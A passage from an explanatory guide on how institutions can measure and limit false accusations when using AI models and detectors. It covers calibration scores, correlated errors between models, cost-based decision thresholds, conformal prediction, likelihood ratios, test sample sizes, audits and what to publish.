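| 20% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is (100 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.10) ÷ 200 = 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points.

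The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting fraud as 1 and no fraud as 0. A claim scored at 95% adds 0.0025 to the total if it was fraud and 0.9025 if it wasn't, so confident mistakes count heavily. The three groups add 27.25, 13 and 5, and dividing the total by 200 gives 0.226. Lower is better for both measures.

Neither the ECE nor the Brier score is enough alone. Half of these claims were fraudulent, so a program that printed "50%" for every claim would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help identify fraud. Its Brier score would be 0.25, only slightly worse than the model's. The ECE also doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, and only overconfidence leads to more wrongful accusations. The table is more informative than either number.

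The agency could correct the model by reading 95% as 70%, 60% as 50% and 20% as 10%, which would lower the Brier score on these claims to 0.19. It would need new claims to test the correction. Even with 100 claims in the top group, the 70% figure would be uncertain, since 70 frauds in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 60% to 79%.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models trained to follow instructions report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Larger models also use the scale crudely. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), Bista, Jadhav and colleagues had two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, estimate the probability that emails were malicious. Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10,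 and neither gave a number between 0.3 and 0.7. *Position* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, can make calibration worse.

Developers can also read the probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer. This probability depends on the text before the answer, though it looks more objective than the model's stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability of the same answers in two contexts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The paper also compared this measure with the models' stated confidence in 20 combinations of model and question set. In 8 of them, the choice of prompt changed which measure was better calibrated. A vendor could therefore make either measure look better by choosing the prompt.

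Another approach is to run the same case many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 runs per question. About three-quarters of the time on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller test with ten runs per question, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions where it was that consistent. These questions are deliberately hard, so the error rates would be lower on ordinary case files.

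Ding also compared three ways of estimating confidence on 50 of the science questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The expected calibration error was 0.30 for agreement across runs, 0.32 for the model's stated confidence, and 0.39 for the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was correct. Fifty questions are too few to rank the methods, but all three were poorly calibrated.

Calibration also gets worse on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that averages a model's stated confidence over the runs that reached its most common answer. The method's expected calibration error was 0.18 on questions like those in training and 0.31 on others. Special training cut these to 0.10 and 0.18, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as high.

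### Why a second model is weak corroboration

If one model can be consistently wrong, an institution might ask several and act when they agree. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

In September, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models with Jev, a system that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All four judged about 5,000 items that people had already rated, such as whether a student's essay met a criterion. On the yes-or-no items, Jev's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error between 0.06 and 0.10. The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections, 84 in all. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each gave the same wrong answer as Jev on 81 of the 84, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on 80.

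Models can repeat an error by coincidence, for example because they all grade harshly. The researchers estimated that the three models would have repeated about 50% of the errors if they had erred independently, but they repeated 96%. Taking the median of their verdicts gave Jev's wrong answer in 82 of the 84 cases. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95%, so paying more for the second opinion didn't help.

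Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. In the collections with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 errors. Differences of opinion can't explain a separate sample of 12 errors on chatbots' medical answers, where the doctors were unanimous on 11. In that sample, the language models repeated Jev's error in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10.

Suppose Jev accuses someone with high confidence and a second model agrees. If the second model agrees with every correct accusation and with 96% of the wrong ones, its agreement adds almost no new evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the accusation is right by 1 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.04. The 84 errors were an extreme sample, but the models still repeated 58% to 68% of all Jev's errors in the seven collections, so their agreement would multiply the odds by less than two.

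Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their individual rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each flag 10% of innocent people and 90% of guilty ones, a flag from one model multiplies the odds of guilt by 9. If the models were independent, both would flag 1% of the innocent, and two flags would multiply the odds by 81. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models' answers, both flag 3.25% of the innocent. If their flags are equally correlated for guilty people, both flag 83.25% of the guilty, and two flags multiply the odds by about 26. The second flag therefore multiplies the odds by less than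 3.

Adding models doesn't help much, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k models is roughly k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent votes of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

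A majority vote can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This problem is unlikely to disappear as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

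Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different companies reduced the correlation but barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), however, reports that panels chosen for the diversity of their models gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels on all ten sets of questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, came on the hardest set, where the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. Diversity seems to help there mainly by producing disagreement. An institution can use disagreement between models as a reason to send a case to a person, but agreement is a poor reason to skip human review.

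### How sure is sure enough?

Even a good probability doesn't settle whether to accuse someone, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Suppose a wrongful accusation is k times as bad as a missed violation, and p is the probability that the person broke the rule. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × k, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × 1. Accusing is better only if:

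(1 − p) × k < p, which means p > k ÷ (k + 1)

If a wrongful accusation is as bad as missing real misconduct, the threshold is 50%, the same as the balance of probabilities. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.

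The threshold should depend on the action. Asking a claimant for a payslip does little harm to an honest person, so an agency might count it as a quarter as bad as missing an overpayment. The threshold for asking is then 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%, while the threshold for a fraud finding could be 95%. An agency that uses one threshold for both will either accuse too many people or ask too few for evidence.

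The number of guilty people who go free for each innocent person punished depends on how strong the evidence is across all the cases, so a 90% threshold doesn't mean a ratio of nine to one. If an agency using that threshold accuses 1,000 people whose probability of guilt is 95% and drops 100 cases where it is 50%, it punishes 50 innocent people and lets 50 guilty ones go.

The rule also fails if the probability is wrong. In the example with 200 claims, the model gave 100 of them a 95% chance of fraud, which is above the 90% threshold for k = 9. If that figure were accurate, accusing all 100 would do 45 units of harm (5 wrongful accusations) and dropping the cases would do 95 (95 missed frauds). In fact 30 were innocent, so following the rule and accusing everyone does 270 units of harm, almost four times the 70 from dropping the cases. Once the agency corrects the scores, no group reaches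 90%, and the score alone never justifies an accusation.

### Limiting false accusations in advance

The system doesn't have to give a verdict on every case. With abstention, it passes doubtful cases to a person, and the institution chooses how doubtful they must be. Conformal prediction is a way to set that cut-off so that the share of innocent people flagged stays below a chosen limit, even if the system's scores aren't calibrated. In the version that suits accusations, an institution:

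1. fixes the model, the prompt and the scoring method;
2. collects n cases in which it has confirmed that the person did nothing wrong, and scores them;
3. scores each new case and counts how many of the innocent cases scored at least as high;
4. calculates (1 + that count) ÷ (n + 1), and flags the case only if the result is at or below the chosen limit, such as 1%.

Suppose a university has 999 essays that it knows students wrote themselves, and four of them score at least as high as a new essay. Counting the new essay, that is 5 out of 1,000, or 0.5%. This is below the university's 1% limit, so it flags the essay. If the student did write the new essay, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance of wrongly flagging it is at most 1%. To flag anyone at this limit, the university needs at least 99 essays that students wrote themselves, because the smallest possible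 result with n such essays is 1 ÷ (n + 1).

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, so the 0.5% isn't the probability that the student is innocent. Bista and colleagues applied the method to a small email classifier and got a false positive rate of 0.6%. If 2% of emails were malicious, 22% of the flagged ones would be legitimate.

Tighter limits on false positives also mean missing more violations. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the usual way of choosing a cut-off for Claude Sonnet 4 gave a rate of 4.0% on new emails. Conformal prediction reduced it to 0.8%, but the model's sensitivity fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 56.4% because it gave so few different scores that the cut-off had to jump well past the target to the next available value. Bista and colleagues said they would reject GPT-4o for this use, which is helpful to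 know before deployment.

Researchers have also tried the method on AI-text detectors. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calibrated detectors on human-written text alone. A single cut-off missed most machine-written text, partly because longer texts tended to get higher scores. Setting a separate cut-off for each range of lengths caught more. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) kept false positives to about 5% on average with only 30 to 200 sample texts, and nearly always caught students whose AI use went far beyond what their instructor allowed. A 5% limit still allows up to one honest student in 20 to be flagged.

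The guarantee depends on one assumption, called exchangeability, that new innocent cases resemble the earlier ones as if both had been drawn from the same pool. An agency that calibrates on salaried workers and then applies the system to people with irregular pay breaks this assumption. In one test, Bista and colleagues calibrated the small classifier on legitimate emails from one source and ran it on legitimate emails from another, and the false positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%.

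*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention under ten kinds of change, such as new topics or different proportions of answers. The system was supposed to answer only when it could keep errors below 10%. Conformal prediction exceeded that limit in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, and a more careful method based on a learned risk score did so in 3 to 5. The comparison is a little unfair to conformal prediction, which in this form doesn't directly limit errors among the answered cases, and the models were small. Still, no method can guarantee an error rate for an entirely new kind of case. An institution can at least watch for change. A simple check for shifts in the mix of verdicts detected 95–99% of changes in how common each answer was, while checks based on confidence missed them.

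The assumption can also fail when the cases stay the same. According to *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the guarantee no longer holds if someone calibrates a model working alone and then shows it other systems' answers. An agency that calibrates a model on case files alone and later adds caseworkers' suspicions would run the same risk.

Confirmed-innocent cases may be unrepresentative too. If an agency uses claims that nobody questioned, its sample will lack the honest people whose files look odd, who are most at risk of a false flag.

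### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Any probability of guilt depends on a base rate, so forensic scientists try to report the strength of the evidence separately. A DNA analyst gives a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result would be if the suspect had left the sample than if somebody else had. The court then weighs this with everything else it knows.

A university could do the same with a detector score. Suppose tests show that 30% of machine-written essays score between 80 and 90, compared with 0.5% of essays that students wrote under supervision. A score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 30 ÷ 0.5, or 60. The university could tell the panel that scores in that range are 60 times as common among machine-written essays as among students' own, and leave the percentage out.

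As with a flag, the panel multiplies its starting odds by the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 60 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 60 to 9, or about 87%. With k = 9, the final odds must exceed 9 to 1 to justify an accusation, so the evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 81, or above 891 if the odds started at 1 to 99. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) shows that various legal standards can be expressed as a requirement that the evidence be stronger than some set amount.

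People often misread a likelihood ratio of 60 as 60-to-1 odds that the student cheated. The ratio also depends on the alternative explanation being considered. If the student says they wrote the essay and polished it with Grammarly, the relevant comparison is with polished student essays, which may score much higher than unpolished ones. A panel can't multiply the ratios from two detectors, or from a detector and a language model, unless someone has tested whether they make the same mistakes.

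### How many test cases are enough?

A likelihood ratio or false positive rate is only as reliable as the test used to estimate it. If a system's true false positive rate is 1%, the chance that it makes no errors in 300 innocent cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An institution that finds no errors in 300 such cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, zero errors in n cases supports a rate below about 3 ÷ n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

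With one false flag in 300 cases, the upper limit on the false-flag rate rises to about 1.6%, and the institution would need about 473 cases with only one error to support a rate below 1%. If a university found no false flags in 30 old essays, it could only rule out rates above about 10%.

These figures assume that the cases are independent, fresh and typical. Three hundred essays by 20 students are closer to 20 independent cases than to 300, because a detector that misreads a student's style will keep misreading it. Test cases are fresh only if staff did not use them to adjust the prompt, since changing the wording can change the verdicts. For conformal prediction, Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 innocent cases, because with only 100 the false positive rate varied a lot depending on which cases they used.

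A detector can have a low overall error rate and a high one for a particular group. Suppose a university tests a detector on 3,000 essays, and it wrongly flags 3 of the 2,700 by native speakers and 15 of the 300 by non-native speakers. The overall rate is 0.6%, but the rate for non-native speakers is 5%. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers the population as a whole and not each group. The university could calibrate a separate cut-off for each group, but it would need enough cases from each and might have to collect sensitive data to sort people. Discrimination law also may not allow different cut-offs by race or sex. If the university can't find a fair cut-off, the alternative is not to use the score for anybody.

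### Testing without known answers

All of these measures need cases with known answers, such as essays written under supervision or claims checked against payroll records. An institution shouldn't use its own past findings as the answers, because they may be wrong. Most of Michigan's automated fraud decisions were wrong, and a model that reproduced them would have scored well if tested against them.

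When no record contains the answer, as with a claimant's intent, an agency can have several trained reviewers decide a sample of cases independently, without seeing the model's verdict, and publish how often they agree. If six of ten reviewers reach a verdict and the model gives that verdict a 60% probability, the model is predicting the reviewers' decisions, and the agency should say so.

Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite statements, of which exactly one had to be true. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. An agency could ask separately whether a claimant's income was above the limit and whether it was at or below the limit. The check misses errors where models accept the false statement and reject the true one. In the researchers' tests, it caught 30% to 78% of the shared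 errors, depending on the data.

A random audit of unflagged cases, like an audit of refusals, also lets an institution estimate its sensitivity and base rate. Suppose an agency examines 10,000 claims, flags 300 and confirms 240 violations. It then investigates 500 of the 9,700 unflagged claims and finds 5 violations, or 1%, which suggests about 97 violations among all 9,700. Its sensitivity is then about 240 ÷ 337, or 71%, and the base rate is about 3.4%. Because the audit found only 5 violations, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to 88%.

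Honest people in such an audit will have to answer questions even though nobody suspects them. The agency can limit this burden by first checking the records it already holds and contacting people only when those records aren't enough.

### Retesting after a change

A test covers only one version of a model with one prompt, so Bista and colleagues recommend scoring a new set of innocent cases after any change to the model or prompt.

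Vendors can update the model behind an undated name, so an institution may not notice that the model has changed. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that, for this reason, most of their requests might give different verdicts if repeated later. Ding couldn't identify the exact versions that produced the main set of answers because nobody had recorded them. An institution that can't identify the version behind a finding will struggle to defend it on appeal a year later.

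Running a fixed set of old cases every week would catch many unannounced changes to the model. Some verdicts will differ between runs even when the model hasn't changed, so the institution first has to measure the normal variation. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran Luna twice on 82 items, it gave the same verdict on 71 of them. Agreement well below the usual level would be a reason to suspend accusations and repeat the full test.

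### What an institution should publish

An institution that uses a model to help accuse or refuse people should publish the following, and update it after every change to the system:

1. The name and dated version of the model or detector, its role in the decision, and the date of the last change to the model or the prompt.
2. How the system produces its confidence figure, including the question that staff put to the model and the number of runs.
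3. The number of test cases, where they came from, how somebody established the right answers, and how often human reviewers agreed if there was no independent proof.
4. The false positive rate and sensitivity at the cut-off in use, as raw counts with 95% limits, such as "2 false flags in 1,400 innocent cases".
5. A calibration table like the one for the 200 claims, with the ECE and Brier score.
6. The same error rates for each group the institution can lawfully and reliably identify, and a list of groups with too few cases to judge.
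7. The probability or likelihood ratio it requires before each action, from asking a question to recording a finding, and how much worse it considers a wrongful accusation than a missed violation.
8. The share of cases on which the system abstains, who decides them, and how long they take.
9. The results of random audits of unflagged and refused cases, with the estimated base rate.
10. If it uses several models, how often they make the same error on cases with known answers.
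11. The date and result of the latest retest, and the drop in performance that would make it stop using the system.
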